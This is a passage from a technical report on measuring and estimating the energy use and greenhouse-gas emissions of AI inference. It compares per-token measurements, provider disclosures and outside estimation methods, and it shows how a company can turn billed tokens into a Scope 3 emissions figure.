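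energy per request = (energy in the full-load period ÷ tokens generated in it) × average output tokens per request

This measurement leaves out the start and end of a test, when the server is partly empty and each token takes more energy. The result describes a busy server well, but it understates the energy per token of a service whose traffic drops at night.

Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, used this approach to test 46 models in 1,858 configurations. They found that handling more requests together, known as batching, can cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. An accelerator has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token, and batching lets many requests share each read. But each user waits longer for the next token, so a provider that promises fast answers may have to use smaller batches.

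Longer answers use more energy because they contain more tokens and because they take up memory that the server could have used for other requests, which makes the batches smaller. Chung and colleagues showed both effects with Qwen 3 32B, a model that can answer directly or reason first.

| | Conversation, without reasoning | Problem solving, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average output tokens | 627 | 7,035 |
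| Largest batch | 512 | 128 |
| Joules per token at that batch size | 0.151 | 0.312 |
| Joules per response | 95 | 2,192 |

Problem-solving responses had 11 times as many tokens as conversational ones, and each token took about twice as much energy, so a response used 23 times as much energy. An accountant who applied the energy per token from conversation to problem-solving would miss about half the energy.

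Processing a request also takes energy, though less per token than generating the answer. Llopis-Garcia counts an input token as 0.30 of an output token. When a request repeats text that the server has recently processed, the server can reuse stored results, and Llopis-Garcia counts each of these cached tokens as 0.05 of an output token. Nobody has published a direct measurement of the cached-token weight, which might be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.10.

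Caching matters most for coding agents, which resend the whole session each time they call the model. A typical call might have 84,600 input tokens, 91 percent of them cached, and 400 output tokens. With Llopis-Garcia's weights, this call uses about 1.15 watt-hours on a mid-sized model, but would use about 4.5 without caching. A short chat exchange, with 928 input and 282 output tokens, uses about 0.1 watt-hours.

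Newer hardware usually uses less energy. At the same response speeds, Nvidia's B200 accelerator used less than the older H100 in 63 of 72 comparisons, with a median saving of 35 percent. Storing a model's numbers in a shorter format, called FP8, can raise or lower energy use depending on the batch size. Chung and colleagues found that FP8 raised energy use in all seven comparisons with small batches and lowered it in 11 of 12 with large ones. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) found that FP8 reduced energy use by about a quarter on fully loaded servers.

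Tokens are not a useful measure for generated video. In Chung and colleagues' tests, generating a single video used between 7 and 322 watt-hours, depending on the model and the video's resolution and length. The average response in a text conversation used 0.05 watt-hours.

### Google's figure for a median prompt

Google has published the most detailed energy figure for a commercial AI service. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, calculated that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. They identified all the models behind the app, including small ones that classify and route prompts, and measured the energy used by the machines that ran them. They then divided each model's energy by the number of prompts.

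| Part of the service | Watt-hours per median prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Active accelerators | 0.14 | 58% |
| Processors and memory | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 10% |
| Cooling and power losses | 0.02 | 8% |

The total is 1.72 times the accelerators' energy, compared with 1.98 in Llopis-Garcia's calculation. Most of the difference comes from the PUE. The two figures are close partly because Llopis-Garcia took the idle multiplier from Google.

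Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a narrower figure of 0.10 watt-hours, to compare with earlier benchmarks. Counting only the active accelerators cuts the result from 0.24 to 0.14 watt-hours, and counting only the tenth of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt cuts it to 0.10. The 0.24 figure still leaves out training, data storage, users' devices and the internet connection between them and Google. Google didn't say how many tokens the median prompt involved, so readers can't convert the figure into energy per token.

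Google reports emissions of 0.03 grams of CO2e per median prompt. Electricity accounts for 0.023 grams, at a market-based factor of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, and the rest comes mainly from making the hardware. Using the location-based factor for the same year, 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, would raise the total to about 0.09 grams.

Garland and Heneghan (2026) argue in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* that renewable certificates don't necessarily reduce a data centre's actual emissions. Elsworth and colleagues defend their use of the market-based method by noting that it follows the GHG Protocol. They also published both the market-based and location-based factors, so anyone can redo the calculation with the location-based one, which is the better basis for comparing AI services.

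The choice of a median is a bigger problem. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and took the average for the model that served the middle prompt. The 0.24 watt-hours is therefore an average for one model, and it would be the same however much more energy the higher-ranked models used.

Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small number of prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy, which would distort the mean and make it vary over time. The median is a good choice for telling users what an ordinary prompt consumes. But a service's total energy equals the number of prompts multiplied by the mean, and it can't be calculated from the median and the number of prompts. Google needs the energy and prompt count of every model to calculate its median, so it could easily publish the mean as well.

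The median also makes progress harder to interpret. Google reported that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, with a 23-fold reduction from better models and a 1.4-fold reduction from busier machines. If Google moved most prompts to a smaller model, the median would drop sharply even if the most demanding prompts still used as much energy. Given such rapid change, the May 2025 figure is probably a poor guide to Gemini's energy use in late 2026.

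### Figures from Mistral and OpenAI

Mistral worked with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency on a life-cycle assessment of its Large 2 model. They found that a 400-token response from Mistral's assistant, Le Chat, causes 1.14 grams of CO2e emissions, excluding training. That is 38 times Google's carbon figure, even though Mistral's calculation assumes electricity from France's low-carbon grid.

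If all of Mistral's 1.14 grams came from electricity at 53 grams per kilowatt-hour, they would correspond to about 21 watt-hours, nearly 90 times Google's median. Some of the emissions come from hardware, but hardware is unlikely to explain the gap because running the servers caused most of the emissions in Mistral's wider assessment. Mistral may have run its servers with smaller batches or counted more of their idle time. It didn't publish the length of the input, which also makes the comparison harder.

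OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours. Elsworth and colleagues point out that he gave no method or boundary, so the figure may or may not include idle machines and cooling. It is also unclear whether "average" meant the mean.

These figures are all from 2025. In autumn 2026, Llopis-Garcia surveyed the published data and found no major provider that disclosed inference energy per token, the figure that customers billed by the token need.

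### Reasoning and agents

Many models can now reason by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. Yang and Armour measured how much energy this adds by running the same models on the same questions with reasoning on and off. Across 44 such pairs, reasoning increased accelerator energy 3.7-fold on average. Allowing longer outputs improved some models' scores further but used up to 6.1 times as much energy.

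Chung and colleagues found a much larger average increase, 25-fold, because they compared reasoning on difficult problems with ordinary conversation. Their figure shows how much energy use can rise when people give a model harder work. Yang and Armour's 3.7-fold increase is closer to the effect of switching on reasoning for the same task. They tested models on mathematics, science and coding, where models often write long answers even without reasoning, so the increase for a simple question could be greater.

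Tokens late in a long output took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as earlier ones. The model has more text to keep in memory by then, and the batch may shrink as shorter requests finish. Energy per token also varies widely between models. In Yang and Armour's tests, two models that generated almost the same number of tokens differed 23-fold in energy use. When Yang and Armour ranked pairs of models by token count instead of measured energy, they got 18 to 24 percent of the pairs in the wrong order.

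Using more energy didn't always produce better results. Only 21 of 82 configurations were efficient, meaning that no alternative scored at least as well with less energy. In each of three hardware groups, a model without reasoning came within five points of the top score while using a sixth to a quarter of the energy. A customer may therefore save a lot of electricity by using reasoning only for tasks that need it.

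Agents increase both the number and length of requests. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, gives an average cost of about 13 dollars per developer per active day. Llopis-Garcia converts this into 23.4 million tokens, or about 276 calls to the model, at the list prices of a mid-priced model. If each call used 1.15 watt-hours, the developer's agent would use about 0.32 kilowatt-hours a day, about the same as 3,200 short chat exchanges.

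That estimate assumes a mid-sized model and the caching rate of one documented session. It would be nearly four times higher for the largest models. It still suggests that a company with a few dozen developers could use more electricity for coding agents than for chats by thousands of employees. Measurements of complete agent tasks would be much better evidence than this calculation from prices.

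### Why a typical query misleads an institution

A university might estimate the energy used by its students' prompts by multiplying the number of prompts by a published figure, such as Google's 0.24 watt-hours per prompt. Garland and Heneghan built a simulation to test how far off this estimate would be. It covers six kinds of request, from general chat to deep problem solving, on four model designs based on large open-weight systems. The median request used 0.297 watt-hours, close to the figures from Google and OpenAI, but the mean was 0.797 watt-hours.

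The mean is higher than the median because the most demanding 10 percent of requests used 58 percent of the electricity. General chat averaged 0.26 watt-hours per request, and deep problem solving averaged 5.46. Multiplying the median by 100 gives about 30 watt-hours for 100 requests, but the expected total is about 80.

Counting prompts also misses some of the servers' work, because one prompt can lead an agent to call the model many times. Garland and Heneghan estimated how much electricity a university with 20,000 students would use for generative AI in a year, under three scenarios. The last column shows how much of that electricity the university would count if it multiplied the number of messages its users sent by the median energy per prompt.

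| Scenario | Messages from users | Calls to the model | Electricity | Share found with the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, current use | 17.2 million | 19.4 million | 17.3 MWh | 29% |
| 2026, university promotes AI | 32.1 million | 44.2 million | 53.9 MWh | 18% |
| 2030, heavy use of agents | 64.6 million | 140.2 million | 287.4 MWh | 7% |

The true total is 3.4 times the simple estimate in the first scenario and 15 times in the last. An estimate that used the mean and counted every call would include 89 percent of the electricity today, but only 39 percent in the 2030 scenario, because agents' calls contain much more text than the average request. Agents' share of the electricity rises from 8 percent in the first scenario to 78 percent in the last.

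The exact factors depend on assumptions about what people ask and how many calls agents make. Garland and Heneghan chose an illustrative mix of tasks and had no metered data from a university or provider. They compared the model's processing speeds with 13 published tests that they hadn't used to calibrate it, and the model was within a factor of two of the published result in 12 of them. That supports the energy estimate for a given request but not the assumptions about use. Their estimate for current use ranges from 3.1 to 47.1 megawatt-hours.

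The 2030 scenario also assumes that efficiency stays at today's level. A 5.3-fold improvement would bring its electricity use down to that of the middle scenario, and Google reported a much larger improvement for its median prompt in a single year. The scenario is therefore more useful as a warning about agents than as a forecast. Even without these assumptions, a median understates the total when a few requests use most of the energy.

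Garland and Heneghan compared their results with the Scope 3 emissions published by 21 Australian universities and found that AI inference typically added only about 0.1 percent in 2026 and about 1 percent in the 2030 scenario. To replace these estimates with data, an institution would need its provider to disclose the mean energy for each type of task and the number of model calls behind each prompt.

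## Estimating closed models from outside

Most AI use goes to closed models. According to Llopis-Garcia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Amazon do not publish the size or energy use of any individual closed model. Outsiders use evidence such as prices, response speeds, chip specifications and measurements of open-weight models to estimate how much computing each token takes and how efficiently the provider's servers do it.

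### Assuming a size and a utilisation rate

Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* estimates the energy used to answer a question with GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general-purpose model in early 2025. The estimate starts from a guess at the number of active parameters, which are those the model uses for each token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, a design called mixture of experts.

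| Step | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 400 billion in total, a quarter of them active | 100 billion |
| Computing | 2 operations per active parameter per token, 500 output tokens | 100 trillion operations |
| Chip time | An H100 accelerator at 10% of its peak of 989 trillion operations per second | About 1 second |
| Power | 1,500 watts per accelerator for the whole site, at 70% load | 1,050 watts |
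| Energy | 1 second at 1,050 watts | 0.3 watt-hours |

Epoch AI deliberately chose high values for model size and response length. Its best guess for GPT-4o's total size was 200 billion parameters, and a study of chatbot conversations had found that responses averaged fewer than 270 tokens. Other assumptions give estimates from 0.1 to 4 watt-hours.

The utilisation rate, the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, is especially hard to check. Epoch AI looked for evidence in hosting companies' prices for Llama 3.1 405B, whose size is public. At full utilisation, renting the chips to produce a million tokens would cost about $0.22, but hosts charged $3.50 on average. If they made no profit, their chips ran at about 6 percent of peak speed, and any profit would mean a higher rate. That makes 10 percent reasonable, but the true rate could easily be half or double that, which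 would roughly double or halve the estimate.

### Inferring the hardware from response speed

Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025), in *How Hungry is AI?*, estimated the energy use of 30 models from how fast they respond. In simplified form, their formula is:

energy per request = response time × (server power ÷ requests handled at once) × PUE

Jegham and colleagues took response times from public tests. For flagship models of undisclosed size, they assumed a server with eight Nvidia accelerators and a maximum power of 10.2 kilowatts, running at about half power and handling eight requests at once. Each request accounts for about 0.65 kilowatts, or 0.73 with cooling and power losses. A two-second request would use about 0.4 watt-hours, close to the 0.42 they report for a GPT-4o request with 100 input and 300 output tokens.

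The weak point in Jegham and colleagues' estimate is the batch size. They chose eight because most commercial models start answering within a second, which earlier studies had linked to batches of 4 to 16. At the same speed, a batch of 16 would halve the estimate and a batch of 4 would double it. Llopis-Garcia's figures come from tests with batches of 128 to 512.

Response speed is some evidence that providers use smaller batches. Llopis-Garcia sets a minimum of only 20 tokens per second for each user, while the GPT-4o result implies roughly 150. A provider that responds this fast is probably not using the largest batches its servers can hold, although generating several tokens at once would also raise the speed.

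Speed is a less reliable guide to which chip a provider uses. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, generated tokens 60 percent more slowly than GPT-4o on OpenAI's own service and 27 percent more slowly on Microsoft's. Jegham and colleagues concluded that OpenAI ran GPT-4o mini on an older chip, the A100, and found statistically significant differences between the two services for longer answers. But their tests can't show why the speeds differ. OpenAI might instead have put more requests in each batch, which would also slow every answer. Larger batches would lower the energy per token, whereas an older chip would raise it.

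### Modelling a large fleet

Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, modelled servers under the heavy traffic of a large commercial service, using the number of tokens a server produces per second, the power it draws and the overhead of the data centre. For models with more than 200 billion parameters on H100 servers, their median estimate is 0.31 watt-hours per query, and the middle half of their results falls between 0.16 and 0.60.

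Oviedo and colleagues work for Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models, but they modeled energy use rather than metering it. Their estimate assumes 500 input tokens and a median of 300 output tokens. They estimate that queries 15 times as long use 13 times as much energy, or 3.91 watt-hours.

They also estimate that a service handling a billion queries a day would use 0.7 gigawatt-hours daily, or 0.7 watt-hours per query, which is more than twice their median. Llopis-Garcia explains that the total includes a factor of 1.31 for networking, spare machines and daily swings in traffic. That factor explains only part of the difference, and the rest probably comes from the most demanding queries, which raise the mean above the median. If a tenth of the queries were long, the total would rise to 1.7 gigawatt-hours a day.

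### Matching closed models to open ones

Jegham has since joined the Sustainable AI Group, where, according to MIT Technology Review, he is developing ways to extend its tests to closed models. In September 2026 the group published CLEER, short for Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range. According to Llopis-Garcia, whose company is a competitor, the group measured the accelerator energy of more than twenty open-weight models on recent Nvidia chips and matched each closed model to the five nearest of them. It then worked out what batch size would produce the closed model's published speed and delay. The result is an average and a spread for the energy per input, cached input and output token.

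This approach improves on Jegham's earlier one because the batch size comes from evidence about each model instead of a fixed assumption. It still depends on closed models working much like open ones. If a developer saves energy with a method that no open model uses, the estimates from all five matches will be too high, and the error won't be visible in the spread between them.

CLEER estimates the energy used by cached tokens from prices instead of measurements. If a provider charges a tenth as much for a cached input token as for a new one, CLEER assigns it a tenth of the energy. This ratio ranges from 0.10 to 0.50 across the models the group reviewed, and it matters for coding agents because most of their input is cached. The group publishes results for six typical sessions but no energy values per token, so outsiders can't apply its estimates to other workloads.

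### Assigning a size class

Llopis-Garcia uses a simpler form of matching. He puts each closed model into one of three classes and estimates its energy use as the average measured for open-weight models in that class. Mixture-of-experts models are in the small class if they have fewer than 50 billion total parameters and in the frontier class if they have at least 200 billion. For other models, the small class ends at 15 billion and the frontier class starts above 70 billion.

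When the developer doesn't disclose a model's size, Llopis-Garcia assigns it a size class based on its name and price tier. Models called "mini", "flash" or "haiku" count as small, "sonnet" and "pro" as mid-sized, and "opus" and "ultra" as frontier. But names and prices can mislead. Developers disclosed the sizes of three models sold as efficient versions in 2026, and all three were large enough for the frontier class.

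Assigning a model to the wrong size class greatly changes its estimated electricity use. Moving it from small to mid-sized multiplies the estimate by 3.3, and moving it from mid-sized to frontier multiplies it by 3.7. If two vendors' models have different estimates only because they were assigned to different classes, the difference is not evidence that one uses more energy than the other.

Assigning a model to a size class can be uncertain. GPT-4o's price puts it in the mid-sized class, but Epoch AI's best guess of 200 billion parameters would put it on the threshold of the frontier class.

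### The same request under each method

The published figures are for requests of different lengths, so the last column of the table restates them for one request with 100 input and 300 output tokens, using Llopis-Garcia's weight of 0.30 for an input token. The column covers the whole site and adds 10 percent for idle machines to the Oviedo and Jegham estimates, which leave them out. Epoch AI's low utilisation rate may already allow for idle time.

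| Estimate | Published watt-hours | Input / output tokens | Watt-hours for the same request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llopis-Garcia, small class | – | – | 0.02 |
| Llopis-Garcia, mid-sized class | – | – | 0.06 |
| Llopis-Garcia, frontier class | – | – | 0.22 |
| Epoch AI, GPT-4o | 0.30 | Negligible / 500 | 0.20 |
| Oviedo and colleagues, large models | 0.31 | 500 / 300 | 0.25 |
| Jegham and colleagues, GPT-4o | 0.42 | 100 / 300 | 0.46 |
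| Google, median Gemini prompt | 0.24 | Not disclosed | 0.14–0.24 |
| OpenAI, average ChatGPT query | 0.34 | Not disclosed | 0.20–0.34 |

The ranges for Google and OpenAI depend on the length of the original request. The low value assumes 928 input and 282 output tokens, a typical chat exchange in Llopis-Garcia's data, and the high value assumes 100 input and 300 output tokens. CLEER is missing because it has no published per-token values.

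For the same request, the outside estimates for large models range from 0.20 to 0.46 watt-hours, which is fairly close for methods that start from such different evidence. Four of the published figures are closer together, between 0.24 and 0.34 watt-hours, but this is partly coincidence because they cover requests of different or unknown length.

Llopis-Garcia made his own comparison at each figure's original length, without the adjustment for idle machines. The figures from Jegham, Google and OpenAI are 2.4 to 7.2 times his mid-sized value, and those from Oviedo, Google and OpenAI are 0.7 to 1.6 times his frontier value. The 7.2 is for Jegham's GPT-4o figure, which Llopis-Garcia compares only with the mid-sized class. The same figure would be 1.9 times his frontier value, so much of the largest discrepancy depends on how he classified GPT-4o.

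Mistral's published emissions figure for a Le Chat response doesn't fit any of the classes. It is 4.7 to 8.3 times Llopis-Garcia's frontier value, even though that value assumes a grid about nine times as carbon-intensive as the French grid Mistral used.

### Do benchmarks overstate or understate energy use?

Oviedo and colleagues conclude that widely cited estimates are 4 to 20 times too high. Bistline explains that standard benchmarks run a model on isolated hardware, one request at a time, without the batching and caching that commercial services use. For Watershed's hypothetical company, a common benchmark gives 54 tonnes of CO2e a year, while the most detailed method in its framework gives 3 to 4 tonnes.

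An early measurement of BLOOM fits this explanation. It found about 4 watt-hours per query, 13 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o. Researchers had run BLOOM on servers that received few requests and handled them without batching.

The most familiar high figure is Alex de Vries's 2023 estimate that a ChatGPT query used about 3 watt-hours, ten times Epoch AI's result. It was calculated rather than benchmarked, and it assumed 4,000 input and 2,000 output tokens, far more than in a typical chat. At the same energy per token, the request in the table would use 0.31 watt-hours, within the range of the newer estimates. Most of the tenfold difference therefore comes from the assumed length of the query, and older chips and a larger assumed model account for the rest.

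Batching alone probably doesn't explain a 20-fold overstatement, since Chung and colleagues found that it cuts energy per token by a factor of three to five. The finding by Oviedo and colleagues is better read as a warning about a mixed group of old estimates than as a correction factor, so dividing any benchmark result by 4 or 20 would be a mistake, especially if the benchmark already uses large batches.

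Llopis-Garcia's values have the opposite problem, because they assume full servers in the most efficient setup. Averaging all the setups that meet his minimum speed would raise the mid-sized value in the table from 0.06 to 0.17 watt-hours and the frontier value from 0.22 to 0.53. In four of his five comparisons for the mid-sized class, the published figure is still higher than the average. For the frontier class, every published energy figure is below the class average.

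So the evidence that best-case assumptions understate energy use is stronger for mid-sized models than for the largest ones. It also depends on knowing which class the published figures describe, and Google and OpenAI don't disclose the size of the models behind theirs. If a small model answers the median Gemini prompt, Llopis-Garcia's value for small models is 8 to 14 times too low. Google's figure would then match the frontier class only by coincidence, because a smaller model on less efficiently loaded servers happened to use as much energy as a larger one in an ideal test.

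The two findings are compatible because one concerns a server that handles one request at a time, which wastes most of its capacity, and the other concerns a server that is always full, which wastes almost none. Commercial services should fall between the two.

### Boundaries, workloads and missing facts

Estimates can differ because they cover different equipment or different requests, or because nobody outside the company knows the relevant facts. The table gives the size of some of these effects.

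| Source of disagreement | Type | Largest value ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators alone or the whole site | Boundary | About 2 |
| Final training run or all model development | Boundary | 1.5–2.9 |
| Low or high reasoning effort on one GPT-5 query | Workload | 7 |
| Length of Google's median prompt | Workload, undisclosed | 1.7 |
| Model one size class higher or lower | Missing fact | 3.3–3.7 |
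| Best server setup or the average of those tested | Missing fact | 2.1–2.9 |
| Data centre in Sweden or Singapore (emissions only) | Missing fact | 9 |

Differences in boundaries are the easiest to correct, as long as each source states what it includes. The Sustainable AI Group and Llopis-Garcia use the same multipliers for the rest of the server and for idle machines, but the group assumes a PUE of 1.45 and he assumes 1.20. The same accelerator measurement therefore gives a result 21 percent higher under the group's method.

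Including model development has a larger effect. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), an Epoch AI guide, gives 0.6 watt-hours for a free chatbot's response to a 100-word message. That is twice Epoch AI's earlier estimate, but it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. Readers who miss this might conclude that chatbots have become less efficient.

Differences in workload are also easy to correct for if the source gives token counts. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o rises from 0.3 watt-hours for a short question to 2.5 with 10,000 input tokens and almost 40 with 100,000. Jegham and colleagues estimate that the o3 and DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models use more than 33 watt-hours for a prompt with 10,000 input tokens, over 70 times as much as the small GPT-4.1 nano. These estimates don't contradict each other, since they describe very different tasks.

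Missing token counts cause more trouble because other estimates inherit the uncertainty. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* derived its default energy values from Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours for a median prompt, which it assumed was about 500 tokens long. According to Llopis-Garcia, it then added cooling and power losses that Google had already counted. For a chat exchange with 928 input and 282 output tokens, the defaults give 0.62 watt-hours. If Google's median prompt used that many tokens, the correct figure would be 0.24.

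The error can be larger on other tasks. For a coding agent's call with 84,600 input tokens, most of them cached, the same defaults give 30 watt-hours because they treat cached tokens as new. Llopis-Garcia's method gives 1.2 watt-hours for a mid-sized model and 4.3 for a frontier one. The size of the gap depends on his weight for cached tokens, which is uncertain, but a figure from short chats is clearly unreliable for agents.

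Outsiders have to guess a closed model's size, the chips it runs on and the number of requests in each batch, and better arithmetic can't make up for not knowing them. The errors in these guesses can add up or cancel out. A method that assumes too large a model and too efficient a server may still get the right total because the two errors offset each other, but its estimate will go wrong when the provider changes the model or the server.

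### What providers would need to publish

For energy, the most useful single disclosure would be kilowatt-hours per million tokens for each named model, measured at the whole site and split into new input, cached input and output. These figures would replace guesses about size, chips, batches, idle machines and cooling. A parameter count would help much less because it would only show the model's size class, and energy use varies widely among the frontier models in Llopis-Garcia's data.

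To estimate emissions, customers would also need to know where the provider runs the model. Llopis-Garcia calculates that size class and location together can change an estimate by a factor of about a hundred. A provider could disclose the region without revealing anything about the model's design.

Google and OpenAI could easily improve their existing figures by adding the average number of input and output tokens. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomed OpenAI's figure as a point of comparison for other estimates but noted that it left much out.

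Trade secrets are the main obstacle to disclosure. Electricity is part of the cost of serving a model, so a competitor could use the energy per token to learn something about the model's size and the provider's profit margin. Epoch AI accepts that this makes disclosure difficult but argues that public confusion, including exaggerated ideas of AI's energy use, isn't in developers' interest either. A quarterly or yearly average would reveal less than live data and be enough for an annual inventory.

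Bistline argues that disclosure would help providers because the published figures have so far been lower than modelled estimates. This may not hold for every company, since those with low figures have the most reason to publish. Watershed proposes a standard table for reporting the figures. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2026) finds that transparency has declined as use has grown, and calls for mandatory disclosure of each model's inference consumption and the location of its computing.

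Researchers could test some of the methods without waiting for providers. Llopis-Garcia has proposed running an open-weight model on H100 servers, logging every request and metering the power, then comparing the result with his estimate. This would check his energy values for a model of known size, but it would not show how a commercial provider runs its own models.

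## Turning AI use into a customer's Scope 3 figure

A company that buys AI reports the emissions under Category 1, as a purchased service, and usually has to estimate them from its bill. The bill may list tokens for each model, the number of seats or only the amount charged. Suppliers rarely say how to convert any of these into emissions, so the customer has to choose a method and find emission factors itself.

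### Four kinds of data

Llopis-Garcia sorts the possible calculations into tiers by the quality of the data behind them.

| Tier | Data | Calculation | Typical product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The supplier's own emissions figure for this customer | Use the figure as it stands | None yet |
| 2a | Exact tokens for each model | Tokens × a factor for the model and region | Access to a model billed by the token |
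| 2b | Messages or seats | Estimate the tokens, then calculate as in 2a | Chat assistants sold by the seat |
| 1 | Spending | Money × an average factor for computer services | Software with AI built in |

A company assigns a tier to each service, so one inventory may use several tiers. The GHG Protocol doesn't require the most specific method available, and it warns that a more specific method isn't always more accurate. A company can reasonably focus most of its effort on its one or two largest AI suppliers.

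Tier 3 is empty because no major provider gives customers independently checked emissions figures for their own use. Watershed's framework, *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, puts Google's figure for a median Gemini prompt in its top tier, but acknowledges that nobody can link that figure to a particular customer's model, region or traffic.

What a company knows about its AI use depends largely on how it buys access. A customer that connects its software directly to a developer's model gets token counts, model names and cache use, but little information about where the model runs. A customer that reaches the same model through a cloud company also knows the region. Buyers of chat assistants often see only credits or numbers of interactions.

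For those buyers, Llopis-Garcia assumes 30 messages a month per active seat, based mainly on British government trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Each exchange has 928 input and 282 output tokens. The input is much longer than what the user types because the service adds its own instructions and resends the earlier conversation.

Both token counts are medians, so an annual total built from them will probably be too low, as with Google's median prompt. The mean exchange in the underlying data has 1.6 times as many tokens.

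### Why spending is a poor guide

A spend-based factor is an economic sector's emissions, including those from its supply chain, divided by the sector's sales. Llopis-Garcia uses 0.1181 kg of CO2e per euro, a 2019 figure for computer services in Austria, because he couldn't obtain a verified American one. He first multiplies 2025 spending by 0.814 to remove inflation.

In his example, a firm pays 465 euros for 120 million tokens from GPT-4o. The spend-based method gives 44.7 kg of emissions and the token-based method gives 5.4 kg, a ratio of 8.3. Across the other models and regions he compares, except in Sweden, the ratio ranges from 1.7 for a small model on the world-average grid to 12.3 for a mid-sized model in Virginia. In Sweden it reaches 46.7, because the cleaner grid lowers the token-based figure but not the price.

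The sector average covers software development and consulting as well as cloud services, so it is a poor guide to the emissions of a server that runs a language model. It also ties reported emissions to price. If a supplier halves its price, the customer's reported emissions halve, although the servers use as much electricity as before. Moving the work to a cleaner grid does not change the reported figure, and switching to a smaller model lowers it only by lowering the bill.

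The size of the overestimate is less certain. Llopis-Garcia's token-based figures assume efficiently run servers. Under his alternative assumption of less efficient servers, the range of 1.7 to 12.3 would fall to roughly 0.8 to 4.6. In Watershed's example, the spend-based figure is only 2.5 times the token-based one. Watershed adds that a spend-based figure could understate emissions if a provider sells below cost or uses a high-carbon grid. The stronger objection is therefore that spend-based factors can't show the effect of choosing another model or region.

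Sometimes a company has only spending data. When a subscription includes AI without pricing it separately, Llopis-Garcia advises leaving the whole subscription in the spend-based part of the inventory and not labelling it as AI.

### From billed tokens to emissions

The cradle-to-gate boundary of Llopis-Garcia's token-based method covers the electricity used to serve the model, the manufacture and transport of the servers, the construction of the data centre, and the final training run. He includes anything that adds at least 1 percent to the emissions of serving a mid-sized model. Storage, external networks and hardware disposal together add about 0.7 percent, so he leaves them out. He also leaves out the customer's own laptops and phones, which the customer already counts elsewhere in its inventory.

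The next step is to put different kinds of token on one scale, with the output token as the unit:

effective tokens = (output + 0.30 × new input + 0.05 × cached input) ÷ 1.339

Dividing by 1.339 avoids counting the energy used to read the input twice. The ML.ENERGY figures already include that energy, because each is a request's total energy divided by its output tokens. Llopis-Garcia adjusts each test to a standard mix of 1.13 input tokens per output token. At that mix, reading the input adds 0.30 × 1.13, or 0.339, times the energy of generating each output token, so the total is 1.339 times the energy of generating the output alone.

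Emissions then follow from two factors:

emissions = effective tokens × inference factor + billed tokens × training factor

The inference factor covers electricity, hardware and construction. Training has its own factor because Llopis-Garcia spreads training emissions over every token a provider sells from a model, regardless of how much computing the token takes.

The weight for input tokens is one of the less certain numbers. Watershed's defaults imply 0.33. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026), a study of how to run AI agents on cleaner electricity, assumes that an output token takes six times the energy of an input token, which implies 0.17. That ratio comes from OpenAI's prices, which are weak evidence because they reflect more than energy. Llopis-Garcia's own range is 0.10 to 0.40.

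Many customers know only their total token count. Llopis-Garcia assumes for them that 85 percent of tokens are input and none are cached, so each billed token counts as 0.302 effective tokens. For a mid-sized model on the world-average grid, the inference factor is 0.1187 kg of CO2e per million effective tokens and the training factor is 0.0029 kg per million billed tokens. The combined factor is 0.302 × 0.1187 + 0.0029, or about 0.039 kg per million billed tokens. It is 0.012 kg for a small model and 0.147 kg for one of the largest.

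| Mid-sized model, world-average grid | kg of CO2e per million billed tokens |
|---|---|
| Central value | 0.039 |
| Uncertainty in the inputs (5th to 95th percentile) | 0.032–0.050 |
| Average of the tested server setups instead of the best | 0.107 |
| All model development instead of the final training run | 0.057–0.114 |

The last row covers more activities than the others, so it isn't an error range for the central value. The third row is the main concern because it measures the same thing as the central value but assumes providers run their servers differently. Llopis-Garcia says his central value is more likely too low than too high.

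### One month of token use

Suppose a company's monthly bill shows 100 million tokens from a mid-sized model: 40 million new input, 50 million cached input and 10 million output. The provider doesn't disclose where it runs the model, so the company uses the world-average carbon intensity of grid electricity.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weight the tokens | 10 + 0.30 × 40 + 0.05 × 50 | 24.5 million |
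| Convert to effective tokens | 24.5 ÷ 1.339 | 18.3 million |
| Electricity | 18.3 × 0.2357 kWh | 4.31 kWh |
| Emissions from electricity | 4.31 × 0.4832 kg | 2.08 kg |
| Making and transporting servers | 18.3 × 0.00334 kg | 0.06 kg |
| Building the data centre | 18.3 × 0.00150 kg | 0.03 kg |
| Final training run | 100 × 0.00293 kg | 0.29 kg |
| Total | | 2.5 kg |

The easiest mistake is to multiply the 100 million billed tokens by the inference factor, which gives 11.9 kg, almost five times the correct figure. If the company ignored the breakdown and used the combined factor, it would report 3.9 kg, because that factor doesn't account for the savings from caching.

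Other assumptions matter more. The estimate for the same tokens would be about 0.5 kg of emissions if the company knew the servers were in Sweden, and 9.4 kg if the model belonged to the largest class and ran on the world-average grid. For the mid-sized model with the less efficient server setups, it would be 6.6 kg.

Estimating from spending gives a very different answer. At 2.50 dollars per million new input tokens, 0.25 dollars for cached input and 15 dollars for output, the bill would be about 263 dollars. At Watershed's spend-based factor of 0.134 kg per dollar, that comes to 35 kg.

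### A small firm and fifty developers

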